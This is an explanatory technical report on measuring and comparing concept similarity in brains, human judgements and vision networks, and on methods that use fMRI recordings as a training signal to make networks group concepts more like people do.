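# Using brain recordings to align a vision model's concept similarities with people's

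## How similarity is measured in brains, people and networks

A vision network is a program that turns a picture into a long list of numbers, which other software uses to label, search or compare pictures. Such networks recognise objects very well, but they arrange concepts differently from people: things that people group together may be far apart in the network, or vice versa. One of several ways researchers have tried to close this gap is to use recordings of human brain activity, mostly from fMRI scanners, as an extra training signal. Testing whether this works requires a way to measure similarity in brains, in people's judgements and in networks, and a way to compare the results.

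Almost anyone asked to pair two of a swan, an owl and a hammer will pair the birds. A network trained only to tell classes apart won't necessarily do the same, because it can distinguish all three perfectly while representing the swan as no more similar to the owl than to the hammer.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used a one-shot test, in which a simple classifier gets one example picture per class and has to sort the rest. When the classes were 50 specific concepts, such as swan and sock, accuracy with the network DINOv2 rose from 74.94% to 85.87% as the network grew from 22 million to 304 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). They then used eight broad categories, such as bird and clothing, which they call "abstract concepts". In this version, the classifier might see a swan as its only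 example of a bird and have to put an owl in the same class. Accuracy was lower than with the 50 concepts, even though guessing among eight classes is much easier, and it fell from 54.37% to 52.82% as the network grew. The larger network was therefore better at telling specific concepts apart but no better at grouping them into broad categories.

The mismatch matters to AI safety because instructions and examples never cover every case. Someone who gives a system a rule relies on it to extend the rule to new cases as a person would, and a system that judges similarity differently may extend it to the wrong ones. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. One standard network represented pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour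 or background. A classifier built on that network and given a lizard as its example of "animal" is liable to include some plants and miss other animals. This result concerns sorting photographs, and applying it to instructions in more capable systems is an inference, though a natural one.

### Embeddings and the dissimilarity matrix

A network turns a picture into a list of numbers, typically several hundred long, called an embedding. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each picture a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. Google DeepMind (2025) describes such a space as one where similar items, such as two sheep, lie close together.

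"Close" needs a definition, and the usual one in this field is cosine distance. It depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and |a| is the length of a. Two embeddings have distance 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

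Suppose a toy network uses only three numbers per picture and gives the swan (4, 3, 0), the owl (3, 4, 0) and the hammer (0, 3, 4). All three have length 5. For swan and owl the product is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Doing the same for every pair gives a table:

| | Swan | Owl | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swan** | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| **Owl** | 0.04 | 0 | 0.52 |
| **Hammer** | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0 |

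This is a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. The diagonal is zero because each item is at no distance from itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper half, so three items yield three informative numbers and fifty yield 1,225. These numbers describe the similarity structure of the set, which is how near or far each concept is from every other. The toy network places the two birds close together. A second toy network might have distances of 0.80 for swan and owl, 0.70 for swan and hammer, and 0.75 for owl and hammer. It separates all three items well, but places the swan slightly nearer to the hammer than to the owl.

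A network's similarity structure is a by-product of the task it learned. Chen and colleagues aim to reshape the embeddings of three families of large pretrained networks, which they use as backbones.

- CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from pictures paired with captions. Its training pulled each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions.
- SimCLR used no text. Its training gave similar embeddings to two altered copies of one picture, cropped or recoloured for example, and pushed the embeddings of different pictures apart.
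- DINOv2, from Meta, also learned from pictures without labels or captions. One copy of the network had to reproduce the output of a second, slowly updated copy that received a different view of the same picture.

None of these objectives requires a model to represent birds as similar to one another. CLIP does get some information about the category from its captions, since people write "bird" under pictures of both swans and owls. When Chen and colleagues computed RDMs for their 50 concepts, only CLIP's had a recognisable block of living things.

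### From blood oxygen to an activity pattern

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the resulting change in magnetic properties. The scanner measures this slow signal in voxels, small boxes of tissue a few millimetres across, each containing a very large number of neurons.

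To turn the signal into a vector, researchers show a person a picture, estimate how strongly each voxel in a brain region responded, and list the estimates. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this list the activity pattern and treat it as the region's representation of the picture. Estimating the responses takes some statistical work because the blood response outlasts the picture and overlaps with the response to the next one. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, showed a new picture every 4.5 seconds. They fitted a model that estimated a separate response size for each picture in each voxel and let the time course of the blood response vary between voxels.

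An activity pattern is a list of numbers, just as an embedding is, so the same method turns a set of them into an RDM. Chen and colleagues used between 5,620 and 7,103 voxels per person from areas of the higher visual cortex known to respond to objects, faces and places. They reduced these to the eight directions along which the responses varied most, computed cosine distances between the patterns for 50 pictures, and averaged the matrices over three people. Each picture had appeared 24 times, because a single response is quite noisy.

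### Comparing two matrices

A pattern of 6,000 voxels and an embedding of several hundred numbers can't be compared directly, because they have no common units and there is no known match between voxels and numbers. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the now standard solution, which is to compare their RDMs instead. Both matrices have rows for the same concepts, here the swan, the owl and the hammer, regardless of what produced them.

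Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two matrices by correlating the entries above their diagonals, taken in the same order. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) use the Pearson correlation in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*. Nili and colleagues prefer rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the distances, because they see no good reason to expect brain distances to be strictly proportional to a model's.

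For the two toy networks, the lists are (0.04, 0.64, 0.52) and (0.80, 0.70, 0.75), and their Pearson correlation is −0.94, though three pairs are far too few for that to mean anything. A network with distances of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71 would correlate with the first list at +0.94, although it barely groups the birds. This is because RSA measures how well the patterns of distances match, regardless of how pronounced they are.

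Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, applied RSA to an eight-layer network. They scanned 15 people viewing 118 pictures of objects, built 118-by-118 RDMs for locations across the brain and for every layer of the network, and correlated the brain RDMs with the network's. The early layers matched regions at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins, and the later layers matched regions further forward. As a control, they tested a network with the same architecture but random, untrained connections. Its RDMs also correlated with the brain data, and in the primary visual cortex they correlated more strongly than the trained network's did. The architecture alone therefore produces some resemblance to a brain, so a positive correlation is weak evidence unless there is something to compare it with.

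RSA also assumes a fixed pairing of items, so the network's representation of a dog is always paired with the brain's representation of a dog. Takahashi and colleagues point out that, as a result, a model that only separates animals from vehicles can score about as high as one that also captures the differences among animals. Their alternative, Gromov-Wasserstein distance, has no fixed pairing and is based on the best match between the two structures.

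### What people say is similar

The most direct way to learn how people arrange concepts is to ask them. In the odd-one-out task, a participant looks at three pictures and chooses the one least like the others, which implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. Whether two pictures are grouped together depends on the third. People would pair a swan with an owl if the third picture were a hammer, but if it were a duck, many people would probably choose the owl as the odd one out. Averaging the choices over many third pictures gives a similarity for each pair that does not depend on any one third picture.

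The largest collection of such choices belongs to THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with photographs of each. Hebart and colleagues gathered 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people online. Because these cover a small fraction of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, the team fitted a model that scores each object on a limited number of dimensions, such as "colourful" or "animal-related", and predicts the remaining choices from those scores. The final version has 66 dimensions and predicts about 64% of choices, where guessing would get a third right.

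Chen and colleagues gave networks the same test. They computed the similarity between the embeddings of each pair of pictures in a triplet, and counted the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's answer. In the toy example, the first network's odd one out is the hammer and the second's is the owl.

An accuracy of 64% should be judged against the best score any model could reach. People disagree with each other, and scanners produce noise, so no model can predict every response. The noise ceiling is an estimate of that best score. For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate a lower and an upper bound for the ceiling. The lower bound comes from correlating each person's RDM with the average of everybody else's, and the upper bound from including that person in the average. A model that scores below the ceiling leaves room for a better model, but if it reaches a ceiling that is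 itself low, the experiment needs better data.

Hebart and colleagues put the ceiling for the THINGS judgements at about 68%, based on agreement between people, and Muttenthaler and colleagues give 66.67%. A network at 50% has covered about half the distance from guessing to the ceiling. When people saw the same triplet twice, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. Hebart and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and participants may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data seems to come from real differences between individuals.

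Muttenthaler and colleagues used the odd-one-out task to find where networks and people disagree. They collected a new set of judgements, *Levels*, sorted by the kind of distinction each triplet requires. On triplets that tested the boundary between two classes, networks trained on class labels or on matching pictures to text scored between 82% and 94%, against a human agreement of 89%. A network can exceed the human figure because the target is the majority answer, and individuals often differ from the majority. On triplets drawn from broadly different categories, the networks scored between 36% and 57%, against 62% for people. The lowest of these scores is hardly better than guessing, but the highest, from a version of DINOv2, is not far from human agreement, so the size of the mismatch depends a good deal on the network.

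Similarity between concepts can also be measured without participants, using WordNet, a hand-built database that links each noun to more general ones. For example, it links "swan" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". The distance between two concepts is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Swan and owl are close because both are birds, while hammer shares only a much more general category with them. WordNet reflects the decisions of the people who compiled it, which may not match how others sort pictures. It classes both bats and killer whales as mammals, but many people would group the bat with the owl. Chen and colleagues use WordNet as a reference for the human hierarchy of concepts and also take their broad categories from it. A network that sorts pictures well into those categories will therefore tend to resemble WordNet too, so the two results are not fully separate evidence.

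### Recordings as a training signal

All of these measurements can serve as training targets as well as tests. Training a network on people's similarity judgements is called behavioural supervision, and training it on their brain activity is called brain supervision. Judgements are far cheaper to collect, and fMRI distances only partly agree with them, so brain data are worth using only if they add useful information that judgements lack.

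Chen and colleagues call their version "brain-in-the-loop" supervision, though the brain data were recorded beforehand. The recordings come from an open dataset of three people who viewed 1,250 photographs from 200 object categories, 150 of which are used for training. The procedure alternates between two steps. The first matches brain responses to image embeddings using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two sets of items with the least total mismatch. The second uses Gromov-Wasserstein distance to compare the distances among neighbouring items in the brain data with those in the network, and adjusts the embeddings to reduce the difference. The other 50 categories, including the swan and the owl, are left out of training so that Chen and colleagues can check whether the new arrangement extends to concepts for which the network received no brain data.

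## What fMRI similarity data contain

Chen and colleagues trained on an open dataset called Deep Image Reconstruction. Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019) recorded it in Kyoto for *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, to test whether software could redraw a photograph from the brain activity of the person looking at it. Reconstruction requires each picture to produce a distinctive response. Teaching a network how people arrange concepts also requires the distances between responses to be accurate, and Shen and colleagues had no particular reason to design for that.

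### The recordings

The three participants, two men and a woman aged 23 to 33, saw each of the 1,200 training photographs five times and each of the 50 test photographs 24 times. The pictures come from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, and include eight from each of the 150 training categories and one from each of the 50 test categories. Scanning each person on the training pictures took about 16 hours, and the whole experiment ran for about ten months.

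Each photograph flashed twice a second for eight seconds, and the next followed without a pause. Participants had to press a button whenever a picture came up twice in a row. They caught 98% of the repeats, so they were evidently paying attention. The 3-tesla scanner measured the whole brain every two seconds in voxels two millimetres across. Shen and colleagues removed slow drifts and the effects of head movement, allowed four seconds for the blood response to build up, and averaged the four measurements for each picture.

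This is cruder than the fitted response model that Hebart and colleagues used for THINGS. *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* (Guest and Love, 2017) reports that the blood response peaks five to six seconds after the neural activity and takes about ten to fade. Without pauses between pictures, the responses to successive pictures therefore overlap. Shen and colleagues changed the picture order from run to run, which kept the overlap from linking the same pairs every time, but the overlap still adds noise to each individual response.

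### Object, face and place areas

Chen and colleagues used three brain areas: the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds more strongly to objects than to scrambled pictures; the fusiform face area (FFA); and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds most to scenes and buildings. Shen and colleagues located these areas in each person with separate scans.

Early visual areas respond to basic features, such as edges at particular positions, so two photographs of swans in different poses can produce quite different patterns of activity. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* sets out the standard account, in which later regions combine these features until their activity reflects what the object is. Researchers can read an object's category from activity in these later regions, and damage to them can leave a person unable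 to recognise certain things. They are therefore a sensible place to look for concepts, though the same paper reports the objection that the visual system does more than recognise and categorise.

Chen and colleagues' training signal leaves out perirhinal and entorhinal cortex, which may matter. These regions lie beyond the LOC, FFA and PPA, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* compared activity in several brain regions with people's reports of how similar objects looked, and these two regions matched the reports most precisely.

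The mix of voxels also differs between participants. The FFA accounts for 2,874 of the first participant's 7,103 voxels (40%) but only 980 of the third's 5,633 (17%). Cosine distance sums over all the voxels, so face-selective tissue probably has more influence on the first participant's distances than on the third's.

### Animals and artefacts

The responses to 50 pictures can vary along at most 49 independent directions. Chen and colleagues use eight of these for their RDM. This keeps the large differences that many pictures share and discards the small ones, which are partly noise and partly finer distinctions. They also average the matrices of three people, which weakens any pattern specific to one person. The resulting matrix has two clear blocks, one of living and one of non-living things.

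Fifteen of the 50 test categories are living things, all of them animals. Without any plants, the data can't separate "living" from "animal", or from "has a face and a body". Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen describe the contrast between animate and inanimate objects as the most prominent in this part of the brain. To test whether appearance explains it, they matched animals with objects of similar shape, such as a snake with a rope. Some regions still responded more strongly to the animals and others to the objects, so shape doesn't fully explain the contrast.

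Of the 1,225 pairs in the 50-concept matrix, 525 consist of one animal and one artefact. A network could therefore reproduce a good deal of the brain's RDM just by learning to separate animals from artefacts. The matrix may contain much less information about whether a swan is more similar to an owl or to a goat.

Each test category also has only one photograph. If the swan is on water and the owl is in a tree, part of the distance between the two responses comes from the backgrounds, which the PPA is especially likely to respond to. Showing each picture 24 times doesn't help, because the background is the same every time. This is less of a problem for the training categories, which have eight photographs each.

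### Noise in the distances

Repeats do reduce random noise. Independent noise makes two patterns look less alike than they are, which pushes their cosine distance towards 1. For patterns with many voxels, the average effect is roughly

measured similarity = true similarity × S / (S + N/n)

where similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance, S is the strength of the signal, N is the strength of the noise in a single response (both as variances), and n is the number of responses averaged. Suppose the noise is five times as strong as the signal, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the true distances are those of the first toy network: 0.04 for swan and owl, and 0.64 for swan and hammer.

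| Responses averaged | Swan–owl distance | Swan–hammer distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 24 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| No noise | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The owl is closer to the swan in every row, but the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.10 with single responses. Individual measurements also scatter around these averages, so many pairs would be ranked in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues computed their RDM from the pictures with 24 repeats, but their training set consists of 6,000 separate responses, five to each picture. The RDM is therefore a less noisy measure of the brain's similarity structure than any single training example, although a network can average out some of the noise over thousands of examples.

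### What a voxel can preserve

Averaging can't recover information that the scanner never captured. Each voxel gives a single reading for roughly a million neurons. Guest and Love illustrate the problem by noting that 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both make 8. If two groups of neurons in a voxel respond to a swan with 3 and 5, and to a hammer with 6 and 2, the voxel gives the same reading for both objects. The difference is detectable only if neurons with similar preferences lie close together, so that the totals vary from voxel to voxel. Differences in timing can also be lost, because the blood response is too slow to distinguish a burst of activity from the same amount spread evenly.

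Guest and Love add a second condition, which they call functional smoothness. Similar inputs must produce similar internal patterns:

sim(x₁, x₂) ∝ sim(y₁, y₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, y₁ and y₂ are the patterns they produce, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A system can violate this and still tell its inputs apart. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, give nearly identical inputs unrelated codes. A brain area that worked this way could distinguish a robin from a sparrow perfectly well, but fMRI would show the two to be no more alike than a robin and a car.

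Guest and Love tested how well layered networks meet this condition by feeding 100 networks with random connections a random pattern and 19 increasingly distorted copies of it. The correlation between input similarity and output similarity was 0.86 after one layer and 0.22 after eight. They then gave 40 photographs to Inception-v3 GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify pictures. In a middle layer, lions were more similar to robins than to guitars, but in a late layer, mopeds were no more similar to sports cars than to robins.

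The late layer discards the similarities between categories, which is the fault Chen and colleagues hope to correct in their backbones. If the later stages of human vision also discarded them, recordings from those stages would do little to correct it. The animal and artefact blocks in the brain RDM are evidence that these stages keep at least some of this structure. The simulations don't show how much of the finer structure they keep, because it is uncertain how closely such networks resemble the visual system.

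### Brain distances and the same person's judgements

Even a perfect measurement of the brain's similarity structure would be useful only if that structure resembled the way people judge similarity. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two within the same people. Its data come from eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large set of 7-tesla fMRI recordings. Each participant had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar pictures close together.

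Chong and colleagues correlated the similarity of each pair of pictures in a person's arrangement with the similarity of that person's fMRI patterns for the two pictures across 19 visual regions. The rank correlation averaged 0.146 and was statistically significant in all eight people, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in rank.

Chong and colleagues repeated the comparison with an encoding model, a network that predicts how each voxel in a person's brain will respond to a picture. Its predicted responses matched the judgements better than the measured responses, at 0.198. They suggest that the predictions contain less noise. Another possible explanation is that the encoding model adds some similarity structure of its own, because it bases its predictions on a vision model's features.

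They then tuned the encoding model to agree with the judgements. Since each person had judged only 100 pictures, they used DreamSim, an existing model of human similarity judgements, to estimate the similarities among the roughly 9,000 other pictures that the person had seen in the scanner. One version of DreamSim was general, reflecting the judgements of many people. For the personal version, they gave each of the 1,792 numbers in DreamSim's embeddings a weight, fitted the weights to one person's arrangement of 80 pictures, and tested the result on the other 20. The tuning minimised

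10 × (mean squared change in predicted responses) + 2 × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the encoding model's similarities and DreamSim's. The first term holds the model close to its original predictions of brain activity, and the second moves its similarity structure towards the judgements.

| Model | Correlation with the person's judgements | Change in accuracy at predicting fMRI |
|---|---|---|
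| Encoding model before tuning | 0.192 | – |
| General DreamSim alone | 0.245 | – |
| Encoding model tuned on general DreamSim | 0.287 | −7.1% |
| Personal DreamSim alone | 0.314 | – |
| Encoding model tuned on personal DreamSim | 0.377 | −9.2% |

The starting figure is 0.192 instead of 0.198, apparently because this comparison uses only pairs of held-out pictures. Chong and colleagues report average gains of 119% and 190% from the two kinds of tuning. Those figures average each person's percentage gain, which can be very large for someone whose correlation starts near zero. The mean correlations rose by 49% and 96%.

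In both cases the tuned encoding model agreed with people better than the version of DreamSim that supplied its targets. The brain data may contain something useful that DreamSim lacks, which would be encouraging for brain supervision. But the encoding model's visual features could also explain the advantage, and the experiment has no control that rules this out.

### Noise or a different arrangement

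A low correlation between two noisy measurements can hide a much closer relationship. The standard approximation is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of brain distances × reliability of judgements)

where reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If both reliabilities were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15, very close to what Chong and colleagues found. They give no reliabilities or noise ceiling, so it isn't possible to apply the correction to their data.

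Some evidence suggests that noise lowers the measured agreement. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* (Chong, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted brain responses with similarity ratings averaged over three to six people. The correlations averaged 0.36 in later visual regions and 0.28 in early ones. Averaging the ratings probably accounts for part of the increase over 0.198, though the pictures and the rating task also differed. The higher correlation in later regions also supports Chen and colleagues' decision to leave out the early ones, and suggests that an average over all 19 regions somewhat understates the agreement in the regions they use.

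Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it blurs a grouping but doesn't tend to replace it with another. King, Groen and colleagues (2019), whose work Chong and colleagues cite on this point, found two different groupings when they compared similarity judgements with 7-tesla fMRI data for pictures from 48 categories of objects and scenes. People mainly separated man-made things from natural ones, putting humans with the man-made things and animals with the natural, and formed clear groups such as transport. These groups were largely absent from the fMRI data, which instead separated human and animal faces and bodies from everything else. The judgements best matched the top layer of a neural network, while the fMRI data best matched its middle layers. If the fMRI data were just a noisy copy of the judgements, both should have matched the same layer best.

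The living block in Chen and colleagues' RDM could also be read as a face-and-body grouping. A network trained to reproduce the RDM may be learning in part that things with faces go together, which coincides with "animal" in a set of categories with no people or plants.

Tuning the encoding model towards the judgements made its predictions of brain activity 7% to 9% less accurate, which also suggests that the two structures differ. If noise alone hid a shared structure, tuning should have left the predictions as accurate as before or improved them. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because DreamSim is an imperfect stand-in for the judgements and almost any change to a model already optimised for fMRI will reduce its accuracy. The loss is also small compared with the gain in agreement, so the conflict between the two targets seems limited. Noise probably explains a good part of the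 low correlation, and a real difference in what visual cortex and judgements emphasise explains some of the rest.

### Differences between people

Noise explains only part of the difference between people's brain RDMs, as with odd-one-out judgements. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people viewing unfamiliar and personally meaningful objects on two separate days. Each person's RDM stayed stable between days and differed from other people's, both in early visual cortex and in the inferior temporal cortex, a later region involved in recognising objects. The inferior temporal RDM predicted people's similarity judgements, and for personally meaningful objects it also predicted how an individual's judgements differed from other people's.

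Chong and colleagues found no such link. People whose fMRI similarities resembled each other's were no more likely to have similar judgements (a correlation of −0.19, not statistically significant). Tuning on general DreamSim didn't change this. After tuning on the personal versions, the differences between the encoding models followed the differences between people's judgements (a correlation of 0.51) but no longer followed the differences in the fMRI data. The lack of a link is compatible with the earlier finding, since the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset had no special meaning for the participants, and eight people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

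Chen and colleagues train on one person's recordings at a time and call this reliance on individual data a key limitation. A network for general use should presumably learn what people's similarity structures have in common, but with three participants this is hard to separate from personal quirks. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* describes a version of the dataset with five participants. Chen and colleagues instead propose extracting the shared structure from large brain-imaging datasets.

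## Ways to train a network on brain data

To train a network on recordings like these, researchers need a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from a target. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce it. A network that already recognises objects has a task loss, which depends on class labels or captions, and most methods of brain supervision add a second term:

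total loss = task loss + β × brain loss

Here β sets how much weight the brain data get. The task loss preserves the network's ability to recognise objects, which it couldn't relearn from a few thousand noisy brain responses. The methods differ mainly in the brain loss. Some versions of this loss can be very low even when the network arranges concepts quite differently from the brain.

### Weighting the training pictures

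An early method used brain activity only to decide how much each training picture should count. In *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2017) trained support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. Separate classifiers judged whether a photograph contained people, animals, buildings or food. The brain data came from one adult who viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes in a 3-tesla scanner.

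Such classifiers normally use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). The value z is positive if the classifier gets the picture right and negative if it gets it wrong, and the loss reaches zero once z is at least 1, meaning the answer is right by a safe margin. Fong and colleagues multiplied the loss by a weight that depends on the brain response:

loss = max(0, (1 − z) × (1 + c))

To obtain c, they trained a separate classifier to do the same task from voxels in seven higher visual regions, and converted its score for each picture into a probability. They assumed that people easily recognise pictures that produce a clear brain response. If two pictures both have z = 0.4, the loss is 0.66 for the one with c = 0.1 and 1.14 for the one with c = 0.9, so the picture with the clearer brain response has more influence on the boundary's position.

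Accuracy improved in all four categories, and the trained classifiers needed no brain data to sort new pictures. The most useful regions were the ones expected from brain research. An area that responds to bodies helped with people and animals, and the PPA, which responds selectively to places, helped with buildings. The weights therefore seem to contain real information about the pictures.

The brain data improved the classifiers much more when they used simple, hand-designed edge features than when they used a neural network's features. Fong and colleagues suggest that the network's features already contain some of the information the brain data add. If so, today's strong backbones may gain even less from this method.

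The method has a more basic limitation for similarity structure, because it reduces the activity of 1,427 voxels to one number per picture. A swan and a hammer can have the same weight even if their brain responses have little in common. The features also stay fixed, so the distances between embeddings can't change.

### Predicting brain responses

A network can use much more of the recording if it is trained to predict the whole response. This requires a readout, an extra module that converts the network's features into predicted brain activity. Training then uses the prediction error to adjust the network, either along with the readout or instead of it.

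In *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, Lu and Wang (2025) did this with the Kyoto recordings that the brain-in-the-loop procedure also uses. They started from CORnet-S, a compact network with four stages named after successive areas of the primate visual system. Each stage feeds a small module with 128 outputs, and a final layer turns the combined 512 numbers into a predicted response. With this design, they did not have to decide in advance which stage corresponds to which brain area. They averaged the five responses to each of the 1,200 training pictures and compressed the voxels of the whole visual cortex to 1,024 numbers. They trained a separate network, called ReAlnet-fMRI, for each of the three participants.

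Their brain loss has three parts:

brain loss = squared error + (1 − mean correlation for matching pictures) + mean correlation for mismatched pictures

The squared error makes each predicted response close in value to the measured one. The correlations make the prediction for a picture of a swan resemble the measured response to that picture more than the responses to other pictures. The total loss also includes the ordinary classification loss, with β set to 40 in the main results.

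Some of the pictures fall outside the 1,000 classes CORnet had learned, so Lu and Wang used the original network's outputs as labels. Training on these imperfect labels could change the network even without brain data, so they also trained a control network in the same way but with β = 0, which removes the brain loss.

The networks were tested by RSA on the 50 test pictures, whose categories don't appear in training. Compared with both the original CORnet and the control, the networks better matched the brain responses of the person whose data they were trained on, by more than 10% on average and 43% at most. In V4 and the LOC, one or two of the networks matched less well than the original CORnet but still better than the control.

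The gains also extended to other people. All three networks matched the fMRI responses of five new participants, who had viewed the same 50 pictures, more closely than both the control and the original CORnet did, except in the LOC, where they again beat only the control. They also matched electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from ten other people viewing 200 different pictures.

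The LOC result is the most relevant here because the brain-in-the-loop procedure trains on that area. The comparisons indicate that the brain loss helped there relative to the control, but that the procedure as a whole made the match slightly worse than CORnet's, presumably because of the labels. Lu and Wang point out that early visual areas contribute more voxels than later ones, so the training signal mostly concerned low-level features. Training only on higher areas avoids this imbalance.

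ReAlnet-fMRI was less accurate on ImageNet than the original network but about as accurate as the control, so the brain data don't seem to have caused the drop. On two tests, it matched people's recognition behaviour more closely than the control did and, at β values above 10, about as closely as the original did.

Lu and Wang also compared the last stage of each network with dimensions derived from human similarity judgements. Brain training strengthened dimensions related to food, hard artificial objects and electronics, and weakened the one related to animals. The weakening is surprising because the contrast between animals and artefacts is prominent in brain RDMs. One possible reason is that ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so CORnet may have given animals too much weight to begin with.

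Predicting responses well doesn't guarantee the right distances, however. Take a network with two features, one for the background and one for whether the picture shows an animal, and a single voxel that responds to animals:

| | Background feature | Animal feature | Voxel response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swan on water** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Owl in a tree** | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Hammer on a blue cloth** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

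A readout that copies the animal feature and gives the background no weight predicts the voxel perfectly, so the loss is zero and training doesn't change the network. But the straight-line distance from swan to owl is still 10, while the distance from swan to hammer is only 1. A prediction loss makes the network represent the information that drives the brain response, but it doesn't make that information dominate the embedding. In practice, most readouts have a penalty on large weights, which gives large useful features some advantage, but this controls distances only indirectly.

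### Matching the distances themselves

The obvious alternative is to train on the RDM. McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a loss that compares a student network's distances with a teacher's:

distance loss = average over all pairs of (student distance − teacher distance)²

McClure and Kriegeskorte had brains in mind as future teachers but used a second network as the teacher in their experiments. They preferred distances mainly because a linear readout needs so many weights. It needs one for every combination of feature and voxel, so 1,000 features and 6,000 voxels require six million weights, and a dataset like the Kyoto one has just 1,200 training pictures to estimate them from. A distance loss needs no readout. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, so they computed the loss on a random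 sample, in one experiment 500 pairs from each batch of 100 pictures.

In that experiment, the teacher had learned from distorted handwritten digits and the student was learning to read ordinary ones. The student made significantly fewer errors than a network trained without a teacher. It did about as well as a student that started from a copy of the teacher's parameters, but copying requires the two networks to have the same or nearly the same design. McClure and Kriegeskorte steadily reduced the weight of the distance loss to zero during training, so by the end the student's arrangement could move away from the teacher's. This is suitable for improving accuracy, but it would be a drawback if the goal were to reproduce the arrangement.

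Training a network to minimize the squared difference between its distances and those in the brain data would also make it copy the effect of noise. In the earlier illustration, noise in single responses made the swan seem almost as far from the owl as from the hammer, so a network that reproduced those distances exactly would barely group the birds. A loss based on the correlation between the two sets of distances largely avoids this, because noise of equal strength shrinks all the similarities by about the same factor.

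Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) applied the general idea to real brains in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They recorded from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques, which measures neurons far more directly than fMRI does. They then fine-tuned networks that could already recognise objects, training them further to make their late stages more similar to the monkeys' responses. Their loss used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities much as RSA compares two tables of distances.

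Dapello and colleagues found that the more closely a network matched the brains of monkeys left out of training, the more its pattern of errors resembled that of people. Such networks were also harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to cause mistakes. Both improvements extended to pictures with different visual statistics but not to object categories missing from the brain data. This failure is a reason for caution about any method that relies on a small set of concepts to reorganise the rest, though the study doesn't show whether the number of categories, the loss or something else caused it. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets.

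### Pulling paired embeddings together

Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP and SimCLR, can also link brains and networks. It puts brain responses and pictures into a shared space and moves each response towards the picture that caused it and away from the others. The group that developed the brain-in-the-loop procedure had already used this approach to train a system called BrainSem on fMRI data from five people (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging the Semantic Latent Space between Brain and Machine*). BrainSem used the same 1,200 training pictures and 50 test pictures.

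For a brain response b and a matching picture v, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(b, v)) / sum of exp(sim(b, v′)) over all pictures v′ in the batch ]

where sim is the cosine similarity. The loss falls when b becomes more similar to v, or less similar to the other pictures. BrainSem relaxes the usual one-to-one matching by treating any picture of the same category as a match, so a response to one swan should be close to every swan. This discourages the model from relying on the colours and textures of a particular photograph. The training also includes about 200,000 extra ImageNet pictures from the 150 training categories, and artificial brain responses made by mixing real responses to the same category.

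BrainSem was also tested on identifying a picture's category from brain activity, using 50 categories absent from its training. Its top answer was correct 25.6% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the previous best method and 2% for guessing. Accuracy was 18.8% without the extra pictures and mixed responses, and 24.0% with only the mixed responses added, so most of the improvement came from making better use of the brain data.

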